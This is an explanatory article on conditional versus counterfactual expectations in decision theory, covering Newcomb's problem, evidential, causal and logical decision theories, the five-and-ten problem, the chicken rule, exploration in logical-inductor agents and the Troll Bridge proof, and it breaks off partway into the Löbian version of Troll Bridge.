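# Counterfactual and conditional expectations in agents that reason about their own choices

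## What is the difference between a conditional and a counterfactual expectation?

Decision theory studies how an agent (anything that makes choices, such as a person or a computer program) should act when it is unsure what will follow. In the usual account, the agent gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. This leaves open which probabilities to use. A conditional expectation is the utility the agent would expect on learning that it takes a certain action, while a counterfactual expectation is the utility it expects it would get if it were to take that action.

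For most choices, such as whether to carry an umbrella, the conditional and counterfactual expectations are the same. They can differ when somebody has predicted the agent's choice. They become hard even to define when the agent can reason about its own decision procedure, because its conclusions about its own behaviour affect its estimate of each action's value. In Troll Bridge, the standard example, an agent proves that crossing a bridge would end in disaster and so does not cross, although crossing would have been safe. Much of the work on such agents comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California.

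### Learning that something is so, and supposing that it were

Philosophers usually introduce the distinction with two sentences about the 1963 assassination of President Kennedy. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true because somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false as far as anyone knows, since Oswald seems to have acted alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) takes the pair from the philosopher Ernest Adams. Grammarians call the first sentence an indicative conditional and the second a subjunctive conditional, which philosophers mostly call a counterfactual.

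The two differ in what we hold fixed. In the first, we add Oswald's innocence, as new information, to everything else we know, including that Kennedy is dead. In the second, we go back to a moment before the shooting, change one thing, and let events run on from there. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* makes the same point with the German nuclear programme. If Germany did have nuclear weapons in 1944, something must have stopped Hitler from using them, perhaps sabotage, because we know he never used any. If Germany had built them, he would probably have used them, given what he was like.

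According to the chapter, anyone who has a full set of probabilities can calculate the indicative answer by dividing one probability by another. The subjunctive answer depends on laws of nature and on particular facts about the situation, so an agent cannot derive counterfactual expectations from the probabilities of the two propositions alone.

The same distinction applies to one's own actions. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a rational agent choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. On learning that she took the $1, one would guess that she had a good reason. Perhaps someone nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she in fact took the $100, then taking the $1 instead would have left her $99 poorer.

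Write A for the agent's action, U for the utility it ends up with, and P for its probabilities. The conditional expectation of an action a is

E(U | A=a) = Σ u · P(U=u and A=a) / P(A=a),

where the sum runs over the possible values u of the utility. It is an average over the possibilities in which the agent does a, and it ignores all the others. If the agent gives a probability zero, the formula divides by zero and there is no conditional expectation at all.

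The counterfactual expectation is

E(U | do(A=a)) = Σ u · P(U(a)=u),

where U(a) is the utility the agent would get if something set its action to a. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, shows how to compute U(a) when the agent knows the causal structure of its situation. Each variable has an equation that fixes it from its causes and a random term. One deletes the equation for A, writes a in its place, recomputes everything downstream of A, and leaves the rest alone. This average runs over all the possibilities, including those in which the agent was going to do something else.

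An assumption that statisticians call consistency ties the two together. If the agent does in fact do a, then setting its action to a changes nothing, so U(a) and U are equal. Splitting the second average into the cases where the agent does a and the cases where it doesn't gives

E(U | do(A=a)) = P(A=a) · E(U | A=a) + P(A≠a) · E(U(a) | A≠a).

Any difference between the two expectations therefore comes from the last term, which is about what would have happened if the agent had done a in the cases where it does something else. Nobody ever observes those outcomes, which is a large part of why people can disagree about counterfactual expectations for decades without evidence contradicting either side.

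Pearl's graphs are only one way to define what would happen if an agent took an action. C(U | a) denotes the counterfactual expectation of U if the agent took action a, without specifying which definition is used. The word "counterfactual" is slightly misleading, because a deliberating agent will take one of the actions it considers, and for that action the condition turns out to be true.

### Newcomb's problem

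The classic case in which the two expectations differ is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice, puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it forecasts that the agent will take only that box, and then leaves. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the predictor is right 99% of the time.

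| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

We first calculate the conditional expectations, counting a dollar as one unit of utility. Given that the agent takes one box, the predictor has probably foreseen it, so the opaque box is full with probability 0.99. Given that the agent takes both, the probability is 0.01.

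E(U | one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

E(U | both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher conditional expectation whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

For the counterfactual expectations, let p be the agent's credence (its degree of belief) that the opaque box is full. The predictor filled the box or left it empty before the agent began to choose, so p is the same whichever action the agent considers.

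E(U | do(one box)) = p × $1,000,000

E(U | do(both boxes)) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p is.

If the agent thinks it will one-box with probability r, then p is 0.99r + 0.01(1 − r). For an agent that is nearly sure it will take both boxes, p is close to 0.01, so its counterfactual expectations are about $10,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. Its conditional expectation for taking both boxes is also about $11,000, as it should be for an action the agent is almost certain to take. But its conditional expectation for taking one box is $990,000. The two methods therefore differ almost only in the value they give to an action that this agent doesn't expect to take.

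People disagree about which pair of numbers should guide the choice. Those who favour one box point out that one-boxers nearly always leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand, and that getting money was the only aim. Those who favour two boxes have a good reply, which *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains by imagining a friend who has seen inside the opaque box. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty. The agent knows this without asking, and might as well follow the advice. The chapter compares rich one-boxers to blonde people in a world where pressing a button marked "blonde" pays a million to anyone with blonde hair. Nearly everyone who presses the button gets rich, but a dark-haired person would gain nothing by pressing it.

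More than fifty years of argument have produced no consensus. Both camps accept the arithmetic.

### Evidential, causal and counterfactual rules

Evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the action with the highest conditional expectation. Causal decision theory (CDT) picks the action with the highest counterfactual expectation, where the counterfactuals follow physical causation. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent takes one box and a CDT agent takes both.

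CDT grew out of a 1972 letter from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker to David Lewis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Stalnaker suggested replacing the probability of a state given an act with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do this, that state would obtain." Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978. They described the evidential quantity as an action's news value, meaning how glad the agent would be to learn that it had taken the action, and the causal quantity as the action's efficacy in getting the agent what it wants. Later versions by Brian Skyrms and by Lewis drop the conditionals and include the causal facts in the description of the possible states of the world. All of these versions recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

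One clear advantage of EDT is that it needs no account of causation, but it depends awkwardly on what the agent already believes about itself. Yudkowsky and Soares note, following Wolfgang Spohn, that an EDT agent can end up taking any action if its beliefs are extreme enough. If it starts out certain that it will take both boxes, it has no conditional expectation for taking one, so it drops that option and takes both, confirming its belief. A CDT agent can still evaluate an action that it is sure it won't take.

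The counterfactuals in a counterfactual expectation need not be causal. Yudkowsky and Soares write the expected utility of an action with a blank connective, "if a, then outcome o", and treat each decision theory as a proposal for filling in the blank. Conditional probability gives EDT, and causal intervention gives CDT. Their formulation relies on James Joyce's theorem that the rival theories agree about how to value prospects and differ only over the point of view from which to assess an action. A counterfactual rule is therefore any rule that scores actions by C(U | a), and physical causation is one of several accounts of "if it were".

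Writers use these labels inconsistently. Brian Hedden has proposed renaming CDT "counterfactual decision theory", but J. Dimitri Gallow thinks the change is unnecessary. Abram Demski, who has written much of the work on Troll Bridge, often uses "CDT" for the whole class of counterfactual rules, so his claims about "CDT" may also hold for rules that don't involve physical causes.

### Logical decision theory

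*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives one reason to look beyond physical causation. It considers a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The programs can't communicate, so a CDT agent treats the other's move as fixed and assigns probability p to the other cooperating. It expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1.

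Soares and Fallenstein think that calculation is wrong because it gives weight to outcomes in which one copy cooperates and the other defects, and two runs of the same program on the same input can't do that. They propose changing the logical output of the agent's algorithm in the counterfactual, so that every physical thing that runs the algorithm changes too. The agent then compares 2 for "this algorithm cooperates" with 1 for "this algorithm defects", and cooperates.

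Logical decision theory is a family of theories that treat a decision as the output of a computation and ask what follows from that output. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* presents the dispute among all the schools of decision theory as one about how to condition on a decision. Functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares's version of logical decision theory, assumes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem used an accurate model of the agent. When the agent imagines its decision function returning "one box", the model's output changes too, and the opaque box is full with probability 0.99. The expected payoffs are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as in evidential decision theory.

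The agreement with EDT is partial, because the intervention keeps only correlations that run through the computation. It cuts others, such as the one between smoking and cancer in the smoking lesion case, where a bodily defect causes both cancer and a love of smoking.

To evaluate an option it rejects, an agent using functional decision theory has to reason about what would be the case if a mathematical falsehood were true. What a given function returns on a given input is a mathematical fact. If the agent's function returns "one box", then "the function returns both boxes" is false in the same way as "6288 + 1048 = 7337". Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operator that takes any logical sentence and returns the probabilities on the supposition that it is true, but they say it isn't clear how to define one. They assume instead that the agent is given a correct graph of which logical facts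 influence which others. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats functional decision theory as CDT with a logical notion of causality in place of the physical one. It faces the same problem, because there was no account, even in principle, of how such an agent could find out what it needs to know.

Soares and Fallenstein also discuss a method that doesn't need the graph. The agent's situation is itself a program, so a "proof-based" agent can search for proofs of statements like "if my algorithm outputs a, the utility is u" and take the action with the best proven result. The search finds copies of the agent wherever they are in the environment, so nobody has to mark them in advance.

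### An agent that can inspect its own code

The textbook problems treat the agent as outside the thing it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare this to playing a video game. The player can think of the whole game as a function from button presses to results, and never has to think about the player. But when a program runs on a computer inside the world it acts on, its choice is one more fact about that world.

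There is no technical obstacle to a program's referring to itself. A standard technique called quining lets it contain and manipulate an exact description of its own source code, and the agent and its environment can each contain a description of the other. The trouble lies in what happens to conditionals. An EDT agent obeys

A = the action a with the highest E(U | A=a).

A appears on both sides of this line of code. To compute the right-hand side, the agent needs probabilities, including probabilities about A, which is whatever the line returns. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in passing that this may make it difficult to find a consistent set of beliefs.

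Sjölander also notices this circularity but argues that it is only apparent. The agent's model exists before the act and causes it, and once everybody has acted, reality may turn out to fit the model. This seems right for a model built from statistics about other people who faced the same choice, but it helps much less when the model includes the agent's own code. "If I take a, the utility is u" is then a statement about a program whose behavior depends on whether it accepts that statement. The model still comes before the act, but the belief refers to the effects of holding it.

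Self-knowledge can also leave the conditional expectation undefined. In standard probability theory, every logical truth has probability 1. A deterministic agent that follows this theory and knows its own code and input must therefore know which action it will take, and every other action has probability 0. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, the conditional probability of anything given one of those other actions is 0/0.

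### What arithmetic can prove about its own proofs

A proof-based agent avoids dividing by zero, but it has to reason about what it can prove, and mathematical logic constrains that reasoning in odd ways.

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is a standard formal theory of the whole numbers. Its axioms cover zero, "the next number", addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Programs and proofs are finite strings of symbols, and numbers can encode such strings, so PA can express statements about what programs output and which sentences have proofs. □φ stands for the arithmetical sentence "PA proves φ". ⊥ stands for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, so □⊥ means "PA is inconsistent".

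The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists three facts about □ that Martin Löb identified. If PA proves φ, then PA also proves □φ. PA proves that if an implication and its "if" part are both provable, so is its "then" part. PA also proves □φ → □□φ, meaning that if φ is provable, it is provable that φ is provable.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) shows that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. An agent that reasons only in PA can therefore never rule out □⊥, even if its designers are confident that PA is sound.

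Löb's theorem is more general and stranger. For any sentence φ about the ordinary whole numbers, if PA proves φ, then φ is true. Löb showed that PA can prove the implication from provability to φ, written □φ → φ, only when it can prove φ. For example, if PA proved "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5", it would also prove that 2 + 2 = 5. To prove the theorem, assume that PA proves □φ → φ.

1. By a standard construction for self-referring sentences, there is a sentence ψ for which PA proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).
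2. Applying the first two facts about □ to this, PA proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
3. By the third fact, PA proves □ψ → □□ψ, and so it proves □ψ → □φ.
4. By the assumption, PA proves □φ → φ, and so it proves □ψ → φ.
5. That is the right-hand side of line 1, so PA proves ψ, and therefore it proves □ψ.
6. From □ψ and line 4, PA proves φ.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where φ is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ means that PA is consistent, and if PA proves it, then by Löb's theorem PA proves ⊥.

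Löb's theorem affects decisions because it lets us prove φ by proving only that φ would be true if it had a proof. For most sentences, that is no easier than proving φ directly. But suppose φ is about a program that searches for proofs and acts on what it finds. A proof of φ might lead the program to behave in a way that makes φ true. PA can prove this from the program's code, which gives □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, though nobody has given any other reason to believe it. In the five-and-ten problem, a sentence of this kind leads an agent to take a $5 bill instead of a $10 one.

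Actual reasoners also hold opinions about sentences they have neither proved nor refuted, so an agent might hope to avoid this problem by working with probabilities. The main formal model of such opinions is the logical inductor, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI devised in 2016. This algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences as if they were prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence turns out to be true, and the traders are computer programs that look for mispriced shares. The algorithm sets its prices so that no trader that runs in a reasonable amount of time can build up unlimited possible winnings while risking only a limited loss. The price of every provable sentence therefore tends to 1, and the price of every refutable sentence tends to 0. At any finite stage, however, a sentence with a long proof can still have a price in between.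 An agent with such beliefs can therefore be unsure what it will do, even when its code already determines its action.

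## How can reasoning about its own choice make an agent reject the better option?

An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It wants as much money as it can get, nothing else depends on its choice, and nobody has tried to predict it, so it should take the $10. Researchers call this the five-and-ten problem and study it because several natural ways of programming an agent that knows its own code lead it to take the $5.

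The problem arose in work on proof-based agents. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the kind of proof that causes it. UDT is updateless decision theory, a member of the logical family. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent's world as a very short program in which the utility U is 10 if the agent's output A is 10, and 5 if A is 5.

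### When the other action has probability zero

An agent that works out from its code that it will take the $10 has no conditional expectation for taking the $5, so it can't compare the two options, though it still takes the better one. An agent that is sure it will take the $5 also has no conditional expectation for taking the $10, so it can't discover its mistake by comparing them.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss gives another example in *A problem with perfectly rational agents and decision theory* (2026). An agent will receive $5 if a coin lands heads and $1 if it lands tails. It can leave the coin fair, for an expected payoff of ½ × $5 + ½ × $1 = $3, or load it so that tails has probability ¾, for an expected payoff of ¼ × $5 + ¾ × $1 = $2. A perfectly rational agent leaves the coin fair. But if it knows that it is perfectly rational, it assigns probability zero to loading the coin,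 so its expected payoff conditional on loading it is undefined. Without that value, it has no reason to prefer the fair coin, so it can't be sure what it will do, and the conditional expectation is defined again.

One could treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division. The chance of tails given a loaded coin would then be ¾ even if nobody was ever going to load it. Pruss mentions this option but thinks it brings complications. A reader of his blog suggested Pearl's do operator, which also gives an answer for actions the agent won't take. Pruss replied that if a perfectly rational agent cannot load the coin, the operator forces a variable to a value it can't have. Suppose the agent also gets one cent for being perfectly rational. It is then unclear whether loading the coin is worth $2.01, because the agent is rational whatever it does, or $2.00, because only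 an irrational agent would load it.

Pruss isn't satisfied with the response that no real agent is completely certain what it will do. In *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events* (2026), he considers someone choosing between a donut and a year of torture, who might well have no chance at all of choosing the torture. We would still like to call choosing the donut rational.

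A little uncertainty can cause a worse problem by making the conditional expectation defined but wrong. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that nearly always takes an inferior action and takes the best one only if cosmic rays have hit its circuits. If it learned that it had taken the best action, it would conclude that its hardware was damaged and pay a large sum to be reset. The best action therefore looks expensive, so the agent keeps avoiding it.

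*More on wagers for the perfectly rational* (Pruss, 2026) gives a similar case with numbers. Wager W1 pays out if a fair coin lands heads, giving $1 to a perfectly rational agent and $3 to any other. W2 pays out on tails, giving $2 to a perfectly rational agent and $1 to any other. If an agent is 99% sure it is perfectly rational, and we hold that probability fixed, W2 is worth about $1.00 and W1 about $0.51, so W2 seems clearly right. But if W2 is the rational choice, only an irrational agent takes W1. The conditional expectation of W1 is then half of $3, or $1.50, so EDT recommends W1. If W1 were the rational choice, though, rational agents would average 50 cents when they could have averaged a dollar. Pruss thinks CDT doesn't solve the problem, because the $0.51 depends on the payoff to a perfectly rational agent that takes W1, and he regards that combination as nonsense.

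Some philosophers would avoid this problem by denying that an agent should have probabilities for the options it is choosing between. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view was "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Deliberation does crowd out prediction*, he discusses two versions that Wlodek Rabinowicz had distinguished. In the weaker one, the agent gives none of its options probability 0 or 1, and in the stronger one it gives them no probabilities at all. Gaifman (1999), in *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, derives limits on predicting one's own choices from a ban on circularity, modelled on the bans that Bertrand Russell and others used against the logical paradoxes. Alan Hájek disagrees with Levi in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, arguing that if such gaps in an agent's probabilities were rational, they would threaten much of probability theory, including the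 usual formula for conditional probability.

Levi's rule may be good advice for people, but it isn't enough for a program that can read its own source code, because the program may prove what it will do whether or not it should have an opinion about that.

### A proof that the $10 is worth nothing

Demski and Garrabrant's proof-based agent works as follows:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "(A=5 → U=x) and (A=10 → U=y)", where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10.
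2. If the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

If the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5, although one would expect the search to find only the proof with x = 5 and y = 10, which would lead the agent to take the $10.

Let φ be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets 5, and if it takes the $10, it gets 0", written formally as (A=5 → U=5) and (A=10 → U=0).

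1. Suppose that φ is provable. Then the agent's search finds a proof of it.
2. In φ, x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent takes the $5, and A = 5.
3. By the world's code, U = 5. The first half of φ is therefore true.
4. Since A = 5, "A = 10" is false. In PA, an arrow statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part false, so "A=10 → U=0" is true too.
5. So if φ is provable, φ is true. PA can check all of this from the two programs, so PA proves □φ → φ.
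6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

PA has proved nothing false, since both halves of φ are true. PA also proves "A=10 → U=10", directly from the world's code. This is compatible with "A=10 → U=0" because the agent doesn't take the $10. The mistake is in the agent's design, which uses these conditionals to determine what would happen if it took the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call a statement like "A=10 → U=0" a spurious counterfactual. The statement is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, and the agent doesn't take the $10 because it has proved the statement. More thinking won't correct the error, since none of the agent's beliefs are false.

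An agent can sometimes rely on the arrow to choose an action. Bonanno (2020) argues in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation* that an agent can safely read "if I take a, the outcome will be x" as "either I don't take a, or the outcome will be x". He assumes that the agent thinks it might take any of its available actions. The Löbian agent violates that assumption by proving that A = 5.

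Fallenstein's note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, explains which agents are at risk. An agent that only needs a good enough result can look for an action for which it can prove "if I take this action, I get that result", and then take it. Because the agent takes the action, the statement can't be true merely because its "if" part is false. A maximizer also has to compare that action with others it won't take. An agent that departs from a fallback option only for a provable improvement has to make such comparisons too, and Fallenstein shows that it can fail in the same way.

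Demski and Garrabrant admit that their example is slightly rigged, because the agent responds only to proofs that favour the $5. They also consider an agent that takes whichever action looks better in the first proof it finds. If this agent tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the proof favouring the $10 is very short. But that proof gets longer if we replace the world's program with a more complicated one that provably does the same thing. The spurious proof favouring the $5 hardly gets longer, so if the program is complicated enough, the agent finds the spurious proof first and takes the $5.

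*UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows exactly how search order affects the choices of one class of agents. These agents have a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether PA proves a given sentence. For each action, the agent tries the possible utilities in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves would follow from that action. Its choice depends only on the true utilities and on the first utility it tries for each action.

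Suppose the agent tries 0 first for the $10 and 5 first for the $5. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the $10, it would also prove "A=10 → U=0", since a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. The agent would then record 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and take the $5. So "A≠10" is true if it is provable, and it follows by Löb's theorem that it is provable. The agent avoids this mistake if it tries the highest possible utility first for every action. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for these agents, no other search order guarantees the best result in every such world.

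Soares and Fallenstein use an order of this kind in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. Their algorithm goes through the outcomes from best to worst, looks for an action that provably leads to each one, and picks the first such action it finds. An agent that runs this algorithm on itself gets the best outcome it can prove. The algorithm can still fail when it assesses another program. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes of 3, 2 and 1, and the program always outputs Low. PA proves that the program doesn't output Med, so it also proves "if it outputs Med, the outcome is 3". If the algorithm checks Med before High, it names Med as the best action.

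### A bet that never comes due

Garrabrant found a version of the problem for agents that use a logical inductor, a market of traders that sets probabilities for mathematical sentences. In his *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), an agent repeatedly chooses between 5 and 10. Its utility U in each round is A/10, where A is its choice, so the 5 is worth 0.5 and the 10 is worth 1. The agent takes the 5 if E(U | A=5) is greater than E(U | A=10) at current market prices, and otherwise takes the 10.

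Now suppose that one trader starts out with most of the money in the market and uses it to hold E(U | A=5) at about 0.5 and E(U | A=10) at about 0. The agent sees these prices and takes the 5. The trader loses nothing on its bets about the 5, because that price was right. Its price for the 10 was wrong, but those bets were conditional on the agent taking the 10, so they are void.

A conditional bet works like a horse bet that the bookmaker refunds if the horse doesn't run. A trader can build one from ordinary shares. To bet on X given Y at a price of q, it buys one share in "X and Y" and sells q shares in Y. If the market already prices X given Y at q, the sale pays for the purchase. If Y is false, all of these shares are worthless, and the trader neither gains nor loses money.

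So the rich trader keeps its money and does the same thing in the next round. Other traders may bet that the 10 is worth 1, but they don't have enough money to move the price, and their bets are void too. Garrabrant concludes that there is a logical inductor with which the agent permanently settles on the 5. The inductor still meets its defining condition, because no trader can make money from a wrong price on something that never happens.

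This shows that a bad logical inductor exists, but not how common such inductors are. In a comment on the post, Sam Eisenstat says these markets are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often consider the worst case, such as a hostile trader with plenty of money. He expects problems found this way to correspond to real ones in superintelligent agents, though he calls that a difficult question. Another commenter suggested adding traders who would keep the probability of each action above some minimum. Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't cost the rich trader anything. For that trader to lose money, the agent has to actually take the 10 sometimes, and it isn't enough for the market to give that action some probability.

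Eisenstat also points out that the simple case has a solution without any such experiments. Suppose the inductor gives probability 1 to everything already proved, and its probabilities obey the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". The definition of the utility makes "if A = 10, then U = 1" easy to prove. Once that has probability 1, "A = 10 and U = 1" must have the same probability as "A = 10". Dividing one by the other gives E(U | A=10) = 1, as long as the agent gives "A = 10" a nonzero probability. Traders then can't push the price down to 0, however much money they have.

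The reply works because this agent can prove what each action leads to. Eisenstat says the example was only an illustration, and that the interesting problems are those where the agent lacks the computing power for such proofs and has to generalize from experience. That experience doesn't include actions the agent never takes.

### The chicken rule

The standard repair for proof-based agents is to add an instruction before the main search that if the agent finds a proof that it won't take some action, it takes that action at once. Vladimir Nesov worked this out in 2011 and phrased it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Others called it "playing chicken with the universe" or "the chicken rule".

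Slepnev (2011) proved in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* that the chicken rule works for an agent in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, and the proof carries over to the two bills. PA proves "A=5 → U=5" and "A=10 → U=10" from the world's code. Suppose it also proved a spurious statement, such as "A=10 → U=0". Since U can't be both 10 and 0, PA would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take it, so PA would have proved something false. This can't happen if PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. The agent therefore finds only the correct utilities and takes the $10.

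The rule blocks the second step of the Löbian argument, in which a proof of φ leads the agent to take the $5 and so makes φ true. Under the rule, a proof of φ yields a proof that the agent won't take the $10, so the agent takes the $10 and gets 10, which makes φ false. PA can no longer prove □φ → φ, the premise required to derive φ by Löb's theorem.

If PA is sound, the agent never uses the rule, but having it in the code is enough to prevent PA from proving what the agent will choose. The agent can't prove this itself, because the argument assumes that PA is sound, which PA can't prove.

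Benson-Tilsen has several reservations about the rule. The agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule doesn't carry over easily to probabilities. The obvious equivalent is to immediately take any action that has probability 0, but in one formal framework this may give the action only an infinitesimal probability, which is greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. The rule also fails in the Troll Bridge problem.

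### Exploration

For agents that learn, the usual fix is exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes each action to see the results. Garrabrant adds two lines to his agent's code. If the market's probability that the agent takes the 5 is below some small number ε, the agent takes the 5. If the market's probability that it takes the 10 is below ε, it takes the 10. Otherwise, it compares the two expectations.

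Exploration defeats the rich trader because some of the trader's bets are now settled. When the agent explores by taking the 10, it gets a utility of 1, and a trader that priced the 10 at about 0 loses money. A trader that keeps doing this runs out of money. Garrabrant's agent converges to taking the 10 in all but a fraction ε of the rounds.

Exploration works only if the agent cannot predict when it will explore. Demski and Garrabrant explain that it could otherwise treat exploratory rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about ordinary rounds. Garrabrant's two lines prevent this by making the agent explore exactly when the market has become too confident about what the agent will do.

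Exploration is risky because some actions are disastrous even once, and an agent that makes many decisions will eventually try them. Garrabrant thinks the larger problem is that the agent can now take an action either because it looks best or because its exploration code triggered it. The consequences may differ between the two cases, especially if somebody is trying to predict the agent.

To show this, he keeps the agent and changes the utility to

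U = (A + 100 · P(A=5)) / 1000,

where P(A=5) is the probability that the agent's own logical inductor gives to its taking the 5. The agent gets a little more for taking the 10 and a lot more for being predicted to take the 5. This is close to Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that knows exactly as much as the agent does.

If ε is 0.01, an agent that almost always takes the 5 has a P(A=5) of about 0.99, and its usual utility is (5 + 99)/1000 = 0.104. An agent that almost always takes the 10 has a P(A=5) of about 0.01, and its usual utility is (10 + 1)/1000 = 0.011, about a ninth as much.

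Garrabrant's agent nevertheless converges to the 10. When it decides, it can look up P(A=5), and exploring doesn't change this number because the market can't predict when the agent will explore. Suppose the agent has been taking the 5. On the rare occasions when it explores by taking the 10, the prediction stays high and it gets 0.005 more. It learns that the 10 is better and switches. The prediction then falls, and so does the agent's utility. If it then explores by taking the 5, the prediction is still low and it gets 0.005 less, so it never switches back.

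This agent was supposed to follow EDT, but its conditional expectations have come to ignore the connection between its choice and the prediction. Someone who favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem could reply that the agent has learned the truth, since the 10 is worth 0.005 more whatever the prediction is. That reply fairly describes a causal counterfactual expectation, but EDT uses conditional expectations. Garrabrant describes the same problem in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. Exploratory defections are uncorrelated with the opponent's predictions, so they bring a higher payoff, and the agent learns to defect. The opponent then learns to predict defection, and both end up worse off.

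The result depends on how good the predictor is. If it could foresee exploration, the agent would get the large reward when it explored by taking the 5 and miss it when it explored by taking the 10.

Demski and Garrabrant give a more everyday example: an agent that explores applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. The interviewer may be unable to foresee a theft that happens only as exploration, or may excuse it as a one-off, so stealing could look profitable in the agent's exploratory data. If the agent adopted stealing as a normal action, the interviewer would see that and not hire the agent.

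## What does the Troll Bridge proof show, step by step?

A troll lives under a bridge that an agent wants to cross. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, the troll blows up the bridge with the agent on it. Otherwise the troll does nothing. Sam Eisenstat discovered the result behind this story. The standard account is Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), which tentatively credits the story to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

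What counts as a dumb reason depends on the agent. For an agent that acts on proofs in PA, the troll checks whether PA is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including "crossing is a good idea", so its proofs are no reason to do anything. The payoffs are:

| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | +10 | −10 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

Mathematicians are confident that PA is consistent, so the bridge looks safe. But the agent proves that if it crosses, the bridge blows up, so it doesn't cross.

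### An agent with one rule

The simplest agent crosses if PA proves "cross → U=+10" and otherwise stays. Eisenstat (2015), in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, used an agent of this kind. PA can reason about it as follows:

1. Suppose the agent crosses.
2. By its code, it crosses only if its search succeeds, so PA proves "cross → U=+10".
3. If PA proves something, PA also proves that it does. It can then work out from the agent's code that the search succeeds and the agent crosses. So PA proves "cross".
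4. From these two results, PA proves that the agent crosses and gets +10. By the world's code, that happens only if PA is consistent. So PA proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which PA can itself prove, PA proves its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So PA is inconsistent.
6. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and U = −10.

So "cross → U=−10" is a theorem of PA. The agent never finds a proof of "cross → U=+10", because if it did, it would cross, and PA would be inconsistent. The agent therefore stays and gets 0.

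Conversely, if PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, so the search succeeds and the agent crosses. PA therefore proves that the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent. So PA can't prove that the agent will stay, because it would then also prove its own consistency.

Troll Bridge differs from the five-and-ten problem, where PA proved which bill the agent would take and proved both the correct conditional about the $10 and the spurious one. Here PA doesn't prove what the agent will choose, and it proves only the bad conditional, so the agent couldn't find the correct one by searching harder.

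### The Löbian version

Demski uses a more capable agent that searches for proofs about every combination of action and utility, takes the action with the highest proven utility, and stays if the search is inconclusive. This agent handles the five-and-ten problem correctly because a proof that it won't take some action leads it to take that action, as under the chicken rule.

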